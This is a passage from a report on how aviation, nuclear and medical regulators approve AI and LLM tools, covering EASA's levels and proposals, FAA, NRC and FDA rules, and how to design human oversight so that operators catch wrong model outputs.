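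Next, the data must be accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the whole domain, including heavy aircraft on hot days, which climb slowly. The developer keeps separate data sets for training the model, choosing between versions and final testing. This separation is easy to get wrong because radar records one climb as hundreds of nearly identical points. A developer who shuffled all the points before dividing them would test the model on flights that were also in its training data.

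The developer trains the model offline and then freezes it. The developer records the data, settings and software used for each version so that an investigator can trace an error to its source. EASA prefers the evidence to be based on the finished model. A developer who claims that the training tools reliably produce a safe model must qualify those tools as well.

The developer then verifies the trained model on the test data. This includes checking that small disturbances in the input do not cause large changes in the output, and calculating how much worse the model might do on new data. For example, if predictions were outside tolerance on 3% of 10,000 independent test flights, a standard statistical formula puts the true rate below about 4.2% with 95% confidence. That figure holds only for flights like those in the test.

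Finally, the developer checks the installed version. Training uses powerful computers, but the model may run on a small one that stores its weights with fewer digits. The developer must document this conversion and show that it has not made the model worse. If the hardware or software changes later, the developer has to work out which parts of the evidence no longer hold.

### A language model in the same process

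Suppose the tool is instead an LLM that answers controllers' typed questions about traffic. Its operational domain would have to describe the sentences controllers might type. The vendor may not disclose the enormous collection of text the model was originally trained on, in which case the developer could not trace the model back to its raw data, which EASA's guidance expects. Verifiers would need a rule for deciding when a paragraph it writes is wrong. If the model runs on the vendor's server, the developer also does not control which version is installed.

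A company could remove some of these obstacles by running a small open model on its own computers and restricting it to a fixed list of answers. The origin of the training data would still be a problem. With so few possible answers, an ordinary classifier might also be enough.

### EASA's four levels

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by how they share the work with a person. The table adds an air traffic example of each. The examples for Levels 2 and 3 come from research concepts in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation.

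| Level | What the AI does | Air traffic control example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with the user and no link to decisions | A program sorts recorded radar tracks for traffic statistics |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | A display shows the controller a predicted climb rate |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under a person's oversight | An assistant in a remote tower carries out repetitive tasks unless the controller vetoes them |
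| 3 | Operates with little or no intervention by a person in real time | A system controls drone traffic |

EASA also divides each of the top three levels in two. At Level 2A, the AI completes tasks when the operator asks, while at 2B it can take the initiative and negotiate with the people it works with. A person can still intervene at 3A but not at 3B. The Eurocontrol paper puts the critical threshold between 2A and 2B, because civil cockpits have nothing like 2B today.

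The levels measure authority, and EASA considers the effect on safety separately, so a system at a low level can still be high-risk. A climb rate is only Level 1 information, but a controller who believes a wrong one could clear two aircraft onto conflicting paths. An LLM that only writes advice would also be Level 1, however persuasive its advice was.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect any Level 2 or 3A system to be approved before 2035.

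### The European proposals

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and gave industry three months to comment, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that it covers supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data. It lists generative models only among the techniques that a future extension might cover. A company seeking approval for an LLM would have to wait for that extension or persuade EASA to treat its model as a special case.

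EASA told Halldale that explanations and human-centred design should let operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely. EASA's conference paper calls for a workable human role, including training, alerts, override and recovery, and warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the human role they expect is realistic in abnormal operations.

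The 2024 concept paper has separate chapters on explanations for the user, teamwork between people and AI, interface style, and managing errors and failures. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants explanations to be understandable, relevant, reliable and timely, with the right amount of detail. Where developers cannot fully explain a network's internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures to deal with the remaining risk. The pilots' federations want to exclude black boxes altogether.

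A regulator's list leaves out some of what human factors engineers would check. The Eurocontrol paper lists 165 requirements in eight areas, partly because it also covers staff wellbeing and how the organisation works. Design teams have applied the requirements to three prototypes, two for cockpits and one for a control tower.

A second NPA, planned for 2026, should connect the general specifications to the existing regulations for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list the rules on aircrew, controllers' licences and air traffic services among those it intends to amend. The specifications will not be tied to these rules until the second stage is complete. EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference describes the first proposal but does not mention a second.

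EASA's concept papers are guidance, not law, but EASA has already applied them to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released the latest paper, Proposed Issue 03, and asked for comments by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules or knowledge. It also explores Level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

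EASA has been slow to develop a position on generative models. Its 2024 concept paper classified LLMs as "hybrid AI", which mixes techniques, and limited its guidance to machine learning. This classification is odd, since an LLM is a neural network trained on data, but it kept LLMs out of the guidance. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, gives the same classification. EASA's announcement of Issue 03 does not mention generative models, but mefby's personal essay *EASA AI Concept Paper* reports that EASA's concept paper explicitly includes LLMs in its scope. Inclusion helps an applicant only if EASA also says what evidence it would accept, and EASA's conference paper still lists LLMs among the "emerging technologies" for discussion at an event in September 2026.

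### A joint standard, still in draft

The specifications state what a developer must show, but companies also want an agreed way to show it. DO-178C provides one for conventional software in both Europe and the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering standards body SAE International has been working on an equivalent for machine learning since 2019. The standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

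In August 2025 the committee still hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the American regulator. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026, and expects the accompanying worked examples in June 2027.

The first edition will apply only to frozen models that developers train by supervised learning, and only up to DAL C. A failure at that level could add a lot to the crew's workload but should not cause a crash. An LLM would fall outside the standard even if it were frozen, because it starts its training on unlabelled text and most LLMs then go through reinforcement learning. EASA's proposal also covers unsupervised learning, so a developer of an unsupervised model would have European requirements to meet but no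 joint standard for meeting them.

The committee left information security and human factors out of the first edition. A subgroup is preparing a separate report, ER-43, on human factors concerns in safety-related AI. In August 2025, the subgroup had an approved charter and planned to consult regulators and choose use cases. EUROCAE lists ER-43 as a draft too, with the same target date of the end of 2026. Because ER-43 is an assessment of concerns, designers will probably still lack a detailed human factors standard after it is published.

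Existing human factors rules, such as EASA's specification for cockpit design, still apply to equipment that contains a learned component. But a developer could meet every objective in the draft standard ED-324 even if air traffic controllers regularly misread the model's display. IFATCA, the controllers' federation, wants authorities to certify AI tools as part of a joint system that includes the controller. ED-324 instead treats the model as a separate unit with its own evidence.

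### How the FAA differs

EASA began with general guidance, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns from individual applications and intends to write broader standards later. When a company proposes a product, the company and the FAA record in an "issue paper" what evidence the FAA will accept.

Collins Aerospace used this process for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs a lot of computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at DAL D. Collins described the network, its operational domain and its training data, and supplied test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper on how this kind of evidence can satisfy the existing rules.

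Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that existing processes can certify machine learning. But their case was unusually easy because a conventional algorithm already does the job. The developer can presumably use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for any number of test inputs. Nobody has such an algorithm for recognising a runway or summarising a weather report.

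The FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on the development process and doesn't address the finished model enough. The agency has described six characteristics of a trained model and expects applicants to set requirements for each. The questions in the table apply these characteristics to the altitude function.

| Characteristic | Question for the altitude function |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its recommendations match the expected ones? |
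| Behaviour | What does it recommend inside its operational domain, and outside it? |
| Expected error | How large will its errors probably be in use? |
| Level of confidence | How good is its calculation, in statistical terms? |
| Sensitivity | How much does the recommendation change if the aircraft is slightly heavier? |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover every valid combination of inputs? |

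The FAA is right that a developer can follow every step of a careful process and still produce a bad model. But evidence about the process helps with rare events, where tests of a finished model are weakest. For example, a regulator can ask whether the training data included any flights with a failed engine. EASA also requires performance tests, so a developer can satisfy both authorities but may have to prepare the case twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether.

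The last row of the table is the obstacle to approving a purchased LLM, because nobody can list every valid question that a pilot might type. The FAA's emphasis on the finished model might otherwise suit a company that buys an LLM and knows little about its training.

The two authorities otherwise take similar approaches. Both want to start with frozen models and avoid the most critical functions. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person and wants the designers and developers to remain accountable for it.

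### The EU AI Act and language models

The EU AI Act does not ban LLMs from safety-critical systems, although the Eurocontrol paper states that it currently rules them out because of hallucinations. Article 5 of the Act bans particular uses of AI, such as social scoring, but none of these is the use of LLMs in safety-critical equipment. General-purpose AI includes LLMs, and one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles) says that a general-purpose system may be a high-risk system by itself or a component of one.

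Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, documentation, records, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. These apply to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take them into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response to Section 2.

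The law has changed since the Eurocontrol paper appeared. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the Act and the aviation regulation. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

The paper's practical conclusion is more accurate than its legal one, because an LLM would struggle to meet the requirements on accuracy and data. The distinction still matters to a developer, because Parliament and the member states would have to change the law to lift a ban, whereas a regulator can accept better evidence.

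For now, LLMs can probably enter aviation most easily as offline tools. EASA's conference paper says a tool may not need qualification if its users fully and independently verify its outputs. If an organisation relies on the outputs in safety-related work without that check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Full verification is practical if, for example, the LLM fills in a form about one incident report and links each entry to a sentence in the report.

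### Approving one frozen version at a time

Some of the experts Hayes and Skogstad interviewed doubted that anyone can certify a system whose behaviour changes. Under both the European and the American approach, regulators would instead approve one frozen version for use within a stated operational domain. Engineers can also limit its output. In the climb-rate tool, a fixed rule could reject any prediction that exceeds what the aircraft type can physically do, and the display could then show a conventional estimate.

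Approval is more complicated than the presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE makes it sound. The presentation states that a deployed model "is software", and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. When a conventional program fails a test, it has a defect, which the developer must fix or report. But the imaginary climb-rate model could be approved despite missing its tolerance on 300 of its 10,000 test flights, because its requirements allow a certain error rate. The human factors engineer then has to ask what the controller will see in those 300 cases.

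Updates are the hardest part of the objection to answer. In a conventional program, engineers can trace which functions depend on a change and concentrate new tests on those functions. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so an update that adds one new type of aircraft could make predictions worse for the other forty, and the developer would have to repeat the whole verification to find out whether it had. This is practical for a small model that changes once a year. The developer of a product based on a commercial LLM would have to repeat the verification each time the vendor replaced the model, or keep using an old version for as long as the vendor supported it.

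A frozen model can also become less accurate as airlines buy new aircraft and controllers adopt new procedures. Engineers can check the climb-rate tool by comparing each prediction with the climb that followed, and withdraw the approval for an aircraft type if the errors grow. There is often no such measurement for checking an LLM's advice.

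## Getting approval for nuclear plants and medical devices

An aviation authority can approve a learned component based on evidence about that component. The NRC licenses a whole plant, including the number of operators and their training, so it has to judge control room software together with the people who use it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for a stated use, but clinicians also use much software that no regulator has examined.

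### What the NRC requires in a control room

The NRC's new licensing rule, 10 CFR Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. Developers can use it or stay with two older sets of rules, Parts 50 and 52. According to *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, Part 53 is less prescriptive, and developers who use it need not seek exemptions from requirements meant for other kinds of reactor.

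The federal regulation *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (eCFR) requires a plant's design to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors engineering principles" wherever people do work that supports safety or emergency functions, including at a local panel beside a pump as well as in the control room. The regulation does not define "state-of-the-art", so the standard can rise as the discipline learns more, but an applicant cannot be sure in advance what will satisfy it. Designers have plenty of settled practice to follow for conventional displays. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) gives the NRC's reviewers criteria for displays, alarms and the way operators move between screens. Designers have much less experience with LLMs in control rooms.

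Other requirements are more concrete. Operators must have a basic set of readings that shows whether the plant is safe, with trends on demand and an indication when a limit is near. The displays must show automatically when a safety system is bypassed, and show directly whether a relief valve is open or closed. The light at Three Mile Island would not comply, because it showed the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

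An LLM's summary would not comply either, because it is an even less direct indication of the valve's state than the light was. A developer could offer the summary alongside the required displays but could not replace them with it. Operators could therefore always check the summary against those displays, although the rule cannot ensure that they do.

The rule also prevents a model from taking the place of the engineer on call. The staffing plan must explain how operators will get engineering expertise in situations that their procedures and training do not cover. The rule defines this expertise as familiarity with the plant plus a degree in engineering or physical science, or a professional engineer's licence. But *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation* (Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues) notes that under the proposed version of the rule, one person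 could advise several plants at once from a remote location. An engineer in that position would have good reason to consult an LLM, and doing so would create the kind of hidden link to the control room that Bye warns about.

### Plants that need their operators and plants that do not

Part 53 classes a plant as "interaction-dependent" if operators have to act to limit some accidents, and as "self-reliant" if they do not. To qualify as self-reliant under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, a plant must meet its safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident, and both the risk assessment and the function allocation must confirm this. Its defence in depth must not depend on important human actions either.

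The most demanding condition is that no credible human error, whether a wrong action or a failure to act, may disable the features that protect the plant. A plant where operators could credibly cut back the emergency cooling, as operators did at Three Mile Island, would not count as self-reliant, even if its equipment could handle the accident unaided.

In a truly self-reliant plant, a wrong summary from an LLM should not be able to cause a serious accident, because nothing the operators are likely to do after reading it can disable the protection. However, analysts have to decide which operator errors are credible, and they might dismiss the possibility that a trained operator would isolate a healthy cooling system, since nobody would do so without a reason. A fluent recommendation from an LLM could give an operator that reason. A company that adds an LLM assistant after the plant has its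 licence should therefore reconsider the errors that the analysts dismissed.

The plant's class also affects how its operators are licensed and how many it needs. Operators of an interaction-dependent plant go through licensing, examination and requalification programmes, and human factors analyses must support the proposed number of operators. A self-reliant plant can use "generally licensed" operators. It must have enough of them to monitor the reactors continually and to keep someone responsible for the reactors at all times. These operators must be able to receive plant data, send out staff and carry out the emergency plan. In both classes, operators must be able to shut down the reactor immediately from wherever they are.

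### How the depth of review is set

The NRC developed its usual review model, last revised in 2012, for large water-cooled reactors. Applying it unchanged to a small reactor could make the review disproportionate to the risk. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) therefore explains to the agency's reviewers how to build a separate plan for each application.

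In a hypothetical review, two companies propose the same LLM assistant to group alarms for operators. In the first plant, operators have 30 minutes to open a valve after a loss of cooling. The second plant cools itself without operator action. The reviewer first describes how each plant will work, including how roles are divided between people and automation and what happens in emergencies and during maintenance, and this description already distinguishes the two cases.

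Next, the reviewer selects the features that matter most for risk and are likely to make people's tasks difficult. In the first plant, the alarm display would obviously be one, because the operators depend on it to know that they must open the valve. The reviewer then decides which of the applicant's human factors activities to examine, probably including the task analysis, the interface design and the trials with crews, and chooses the standards for judging them. In the second plant, the reviewer might look mainly at whether a misleading list of alarms could lead someone to disable the cooling. The first company would therefore have to produce far more evidence than the second, even though the software is identical.

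This is a sensible use of reviewers' time as long as the plant is in the right class. But according to NRC slides on the rule, traditional methods of function allocation may not suit self-reliant plants, and new ways are needed to assess how well a plant withstands human error. The agency has thus made resistance to human error a condition for a lighter review before settling how to measure it. NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) lists a report on function allocation that still has no publication date. The lack of a settled measure matters least for a reactor whose coolant circulates by natural physical processes, with no valve that anyone could close by mistake, and more when the claim to withstand human error depends on software that locks operators out of certain actions.

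Some in the profession worry that the rule changes could weaken human factors requirements. Before the final rule, HFES, the American human factors society, asked that regulators maintain the existing human factors regulations and guidelines "at a minimum".

### Remote and autonomous operation

Two more reports on the NRC's list concern plants with few or no operators on site, one on remote operation (April 2026) and one on autonomous operation (May 2026). According to Morrow and Hughes Green, the first identifies the main human factors challenges of remote operation, as a basis for later guidance. The second defines autonomy and examines how greater autonomy affects the need for new review guidance. Both are research reports, so they add no requirements for applicants.

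An earlier paper from the work on remote operation, by Hughes Green and colleagues, shows what reviewers may ask about. It distinguishes remote monitoring, where people off site only watch the data, from remote operation, where they control the reactor. The distinction is less clear when the people watching begin to recommend actions to the local crew. Hughes Green and colleagues suggest that it may then depend on who is responsible for the decision and who works the controls. The same question applies to an LLM that recommends actions, although an LLM cannot be responsible for the decision.

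Remote operators cannot hear a pump or walk over to it, so they depend on sensors and video. If they run several sites, their workload may rise sharply, as studies of remote air traffic control and shipping found. They may also confuse one reactor with another. During a handover to a local control room, small differences in colours or terms between the two rooms' displays could mislead someone about the state of the plant. Both crews also have to be certain who is in control.

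An LLM that summarised the state of several reactors could make this confusion worse. In the HALoGEN study, naming the wrong entity was a common type of error in summaries, and an LLM that wrote "unit 3" instead of "unit 4" would be making it. Some remote plants would have no staff on site to notice the mistake.

Hughes Green and colleagues call anything "autonomous" if it can achieve a result without direct human action. A reactor that cools itself by natural circulation is autonomous in this sense without any software, and AI and machine learning are other ways to provide autonomy. Morrow and Hughes Green think the hardest case is a highly autonomous plant whose operators must still step in when something unforeseen happens, because they have to understand what the automation is doing and anticipate its limits. The operators' task is much simpler if they can only shut the reactor down.

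Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies* surveys what the industry may build, up to fully autonomous reactors. It leaves to later reports the question of whether existing guidance is adequate.

### What the NRC has said about AI

The NRC's account of its work on AI, which it now mostly calls "super intelligence", mentions no rule or guidance written for generative models. In June 2023, the agency began checking whether its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides could accommodate AI. It reported in October 2024 that the framework was generally sufficient, though clarification might help in some areas.

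There is a good case for this conclusion. The requirement for a direct indication of a valve's position protects operators from a wrong LLM as well as from a badly wired light, and it will still apply to the next model. But general rules do not specify how many false statements in a thousand summaries would be too many, or how an applicant can show that operators will catch them.

They also leave open how to assess updates to a model. The company that runs an existing American plant evaluates each proposed change and asks the NRC for approval first only if the change passes certain thresholds. An engineer can evaluate a replacement pump by comparing its specifications with those of the old one. A new version of a commercial LLM may not come with a specification to compare, so the engineer would have to test it on the plant's own cases before deciding how significant the change was.

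The agenda of the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* shows that the industry is putting much of its effort into documents. Many industry talks in 2025 and 2026 covered tasks such as searching a company's records or drafting licence applications. The company NuclearN spoke about nuclear uses of LLMs as early as November 2021, well before the time when, as Bye remembers it, nobody was mentioning AI and nuclear power together. The NRC and two national laboratories presented a trial safety analysis of a machine learning system that monitors the condition of equipment, a much narrower task than advising operators. The NRC also has a working group on gaps in its AI rules.

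### The report for the British regulator

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned a more detailed analysis from Adelard, a safety consultancy. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) covers AI in general, but mostly frozen models, and includes some passages on LLMs. It is advice to the regulator, not ONR policy.

Adelard wants analysts to study the whole system before they analyse the hazards of the model inside it. The system includes the equipment around the model, any automatic monitors, the interface and the people. Adelard recommends this order because nobody can list in advance all the ways a model may fail. The training data act as the model's specification, and they may not match what the designer intended.

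British nuclear regulators expect two kinds of evidence for computer-based systems: proof that the developer followed excellent practice throughout, and an independent assessment of the finished system. Adelard finds both weaker for AI. Good practice is still changing quickly, so it is hard to say which practices a developer should follow. Independent assessors can often do little more than test the trained model, which has too many possible inputs for testing alone to be convincing. Much of the safety argument must therefore rest on what surrounds the model.

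The report says developers cannot generally eliminate LLM hallucinations, so the wider system must detect and correct them. It also warns that commercial products will increasingly contain code written by LLMs. A plant could ban LLMs from its control room and still buy a pump controller programmed partly by one. This is less worrying than using an LLM in the control room, because engineers can review and test the controller's code before anyone installs it, whereas a summary that an LLM writes during an emergency gets no such review.

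Adelard also expects that operators may have to become "intelligent supervisors" who can recognise the symptoms of a failing AI system and diagnose the fault. The interface would need to let them question the model's reasoning, its data and the way it presents results. Adelard recognises this is difficult, partly because methods such as task analysis need an accurate description of how the system behaves.

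I09's criticism about cockpits, that people do not use tools as the rules assume, also applies to this plan. During a disturbance, operators would have to diagnose the plant and the model together. A failing pump vibrates or loses pressure, but the only sign of a false summary may be one sentence that disagrees with a gauge. If the operator asks the LLM to explain its summary, the explanation may also be wrong. Training would help operators who have an independent reading to compare with the summary, but without one, even a well-trained operator would have little to diagnose from. Adelard's suggestion of checking results periodically for trends is more practical, since engineers could do it outside the control room and with more time.

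### The usability process for medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices follow an international standard for usability engineering, IEC 62366-1, and the FDA's guidance sets out much the same process. The manufacturer first describes who will use the device, for which patients and in what surroundings. It then looks for use-related hazards, which are ways that using the device could harm someone even when nothing in it has broken. For example, an infusion pump that is working perfectly may still deliver ten times the right dose if a nurse misses a decimal point.

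The manufacturer identifies the critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. It reduces the risks, preferably by changing the design, since people forget training and overlook warnings. It tests early versions with users and corrects what goes wrong. Finally, it runs a validation test in which people representative of the intended users carry out the critical tasks with the finished design. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the FDA revised its main human factors guidance on 3 August 2026 and kept this framework.

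The process fits an LLM less well. In the earlier example of record summaries for the night shift, the intended user is a tired doctor, and one critical task is checking for allergies before prescribing. Usability engineers can list every screen that an infusion pump might show a nurse, but an LLM's text is also part of the interface, and it is different for every patient.

This creates a gap between the software team and the usability team. When a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, the software team may tolerate the omission because the doctor is supposed to check the record. The usability team may test doctors only with correct summaries, because its job is to study the user, not the model. Each team would be relying on the other, and neither would have tested doctors with a wrong summary. The final test therefore has to include wrong summaries, and the manufacturer has to measure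 separately how often the model produces them.

*Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026), a review of generative AI for decisions about patient care, describes a study that gives some evidence of what such a test might find. Primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained errors. More than half of the physicians failed to find and correct all the errors, and 35% to 45% submitted erroneous messages without any edits. These results may not apply to summaries for a night shift, and a doctor about to prescribe might read more carefully. Still, a manufacturer that relies on a physician's review as its main protection should have to show that its own users do better than the physicians in this study.

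### When the FDA expects a final user test

The FDA finalised guidance in May 2026 on how much human factors evidence a manufacturer must submit. Strochlic (2026), of the consultancy Emergo by UL, describes it as a companion to the main guidance. The new guidance sorts submissions into three categories, the highest of which requires a full human factors report with the results of the validation test. DiAngelo, in *Final human factors submissions guidance offers revamped documentation system*, says it adds considerations about interface complexity and the analysis of use-related risks.

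The final version also changed when that test is necessary (humanfactors.ca, *Decision Point D and Other Changes*). A device with new or altered critical tasks no longer falls automatically into the highest category. The manufacturer can instead argue that the interface is simple, that similar interfaces have a good history of use and that existing controls deal with the risk.

This is reasonable for a new model of a familiar thermometer, but it could be dangerous for an LLM. A chat window is very simple and nearly everyone has used one, but the text in it may be false and the reader may believe it. A manufacturer could accurately describe the interface as a simple, familiar text box and avoid the one test that would show whether clinicians notice false statements. The FDA's reviewers can reject such an argument, and they should treat the generated text as part of the interface when they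 judge how simple an LLM's interface is.

### FDA rules for AI and for changes to it

The FDA has no separate approval route for generative models. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in general, most of which use narrow models to analyse medical images or signals. The guidance covers a device's whole life, from the description of the model and its data to monitoring after sale, and includes advice on testing usability.

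A medical device manufacturer can get some future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress put these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, the manufacturer of a chest-scan classifier might plan to retrain it each year on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one on a fixed set of tests. The manufacturer doesn't need to make a new submission for a change that stays within the plan.

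This is more flexible than the aviation approach, in which the developer seeks approval for each frozen version. It suits a manufacturer that trains its own model, but a company that builds on a commercial LLM would struggle to describe the vendor's next model before it exists. The company could promise to run the same tests on the new model, but that model might make kinds of errors that those tests were not designed to find.

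At the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, on 20 and 21 November 2024, the FDA asked what evidence should be needed before the sale of devices that use generative models, how to control their risks and how to monitor them after sale. Members wanted users to have clear information about the model and manufacturers to keep checking its performance in real use. In November 2025 the committee considered generative devices for mental health, where a patient may talk to the model with no clinician present. One of the main dangers it discussed was that a model would miss signs of suicidal thinking. The committee's advice does not bind manufacturers.

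In October 2023, the FDA stated that it had not authorised any device that used generative AI or ran on an LLM. That statement is three years old, so such a device may exist today. A hospital that hears of one should read the FDA's authorisation to see exactly what it covers. For example, an insulin adviser might calculate doses with conventional rules and use an LLM only to phrase the messages. Authorisation of that product would be very little evidence that an LLM can safely choose a dose.

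### Software that reaches the bedside without device review

Some software that advises clinicians is not legally a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as patient records or treatment guidelines, and must be intended to support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

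An LLM that reads notes and suggests treatments to doctors could easily meet the first three conditions, but the fourth is harder. A developer can make the LLM cite a guideline for each suggestion, and the doctor can read it, but the citation does not prove that the model based its suggestion on that guideline or applied it correctly to this patient. Doctors also may not review the basis for a suggestion even when they can. The physicians who sent the erroneous messages were able to edit them first.

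The FDA loosened its interpretation in January 2026. It said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. The pilots' federations want the opposite for cockpits. A single answer is quicker to read, and sometimes only one treatment is acceptable. But the software has to determine when that is true, and a doctor who sees one option isn't reminded that others exist.

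Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on the use its maker intends, and makers of general chatbots do not sell them for diagnosis. A doctor can still describe a patient's symptoms to one and ask what is wrong. The FDA may never review this use, because it regulates products and leaves the practice of medicine to clinicians.

Note-taking tools usually do not go through device review because their purpose is to document care. They record the conversation between clinician and patient and turn it into a structured note. According to Dullabh and colleagues, this saves clinicians time on documentation and lets them give more attention to the patient.

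The note can still affect treatment. Suppose a patient says she has stopped taking a blood thinner, but the note lists it as a current medication. The doctor misses the error at the end of a long clinic and signs the note. A surgeon who reads it may then delay an operation, or an approved decision-support device may base its advice on the false entry. The FDA did not examine the tool that produced that entry, even if it examined the device carefully.

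The hospital is often the only organisation left to ask how people will use any of these tools. Dullabh and colleagues call for policies that match the use of generative AI to its risk, independent testing, and regular checks for declining performance. They also note that hospitals need money and technical staff to introduce such tools and train users. Small hospitals are therefore least able to do the work that a regulator would otherwise have required of the manufacturer.

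The table compares the American rules for the two industries.

| | Nuclear plant | Medical device |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator approves | The plant, with its staffing plan and training programmes | A device for a stated use |
| Who reviews the human factors evidence | NRC specialists, in a depth that depends on the risk and the operators' role | The FDA, in a depth that depends on the submission's category; only the hospital, if anyone, for tools that are not devices |
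| How changes are handled | The operating company evaluates each change and seeks approval for those above set thresholds | The manufacturer makes a new submission for significant changes, unless an agreed change plan covers them |

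## Designing the operator's oversight

A regulator can accept an imperfect model more easily if a person checks its output, so much of the safety argument for an LLM will depend on that person. EASA and the EU AI Act both call for human oversight, which means that a person can actually notice when a system is wrong and correct or stop it in time. Bye asks whether there can be human oversight "without human insight", and the designers of an LLM assistant have to answer that question for each task they give it.

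### What it takes to catch an error

Suppose the level in a cooling-water tank appears to fall. An LLM tells the operator that a pipe is leaking and recommends closing the valve that isolates it. In fact the pipe is sound and the level sensor has failed. The operator will prevent the mistake only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The operator sees the output in time.
2. The operator has evidence that does not come from the model.
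3. The operator can tell that the output is wrong.
4. The operator has the authority to reject it.
5. The operator can do something else instead.

If each of the five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). In practice they are likely to fail together, because an operator who has no time to check the advice in an emergency also has little time for an alternative.

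A generative model makes every condition harder to meet, starting with time. In an experiment with radiologists, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4's plain diagnoses averaged 63 words and its step-by-step explanations 189. At 240 words a minute, an operator would need 16 seconds to read the first and 47 to read the second, before checking anything. A sudden event can startle a pilot badly enough to disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds, according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*.

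Independent evidence might come from another level sensor, or from a flow reading that a leak would change. Asking the LLM to check its own answer does not help, because it would use the same failed sensor. The operator also has less reason to open the alarms, trends and logs once the LLM has combined them into a paragraph.

To recognise an error, the operator needs knowledge of the plant and some sign that a check is necessary. Conventional software can mark a failed sensor's reading as invalid, but an LLM's prose may give no such sign. Fluent prose probably makes people check less, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says the studies it identified did not test this directly.

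Operators must be able to use their authority to overrule the system in practice. The assistant for remote control towers acts unless the controller vetoes it, so it goes ahead whether the controller agrees or has not looked yet. An operator who doubts an LLM's recommendation may have to defend a hunch against a paragraph of reasons, and explain the delay to a manager if the LLM was right. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper about nuclear safety reviews, Stein (2026) warns that rules requiring independent judgement will not be enough if schedule pressure or reputational risk penalises people who challenge the AI.

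An operator who rejects the advice still has to deal with the falling level, which requires a procedure, working equipment and enough recent practice to continue unaided. Even knowing that there is no leak, the operator still has to find the failed sensor, and must start the diagnosis again with less time than before.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Most of the experiments test whether people can tell that advice is wrong, and the clearest figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early example, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

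| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
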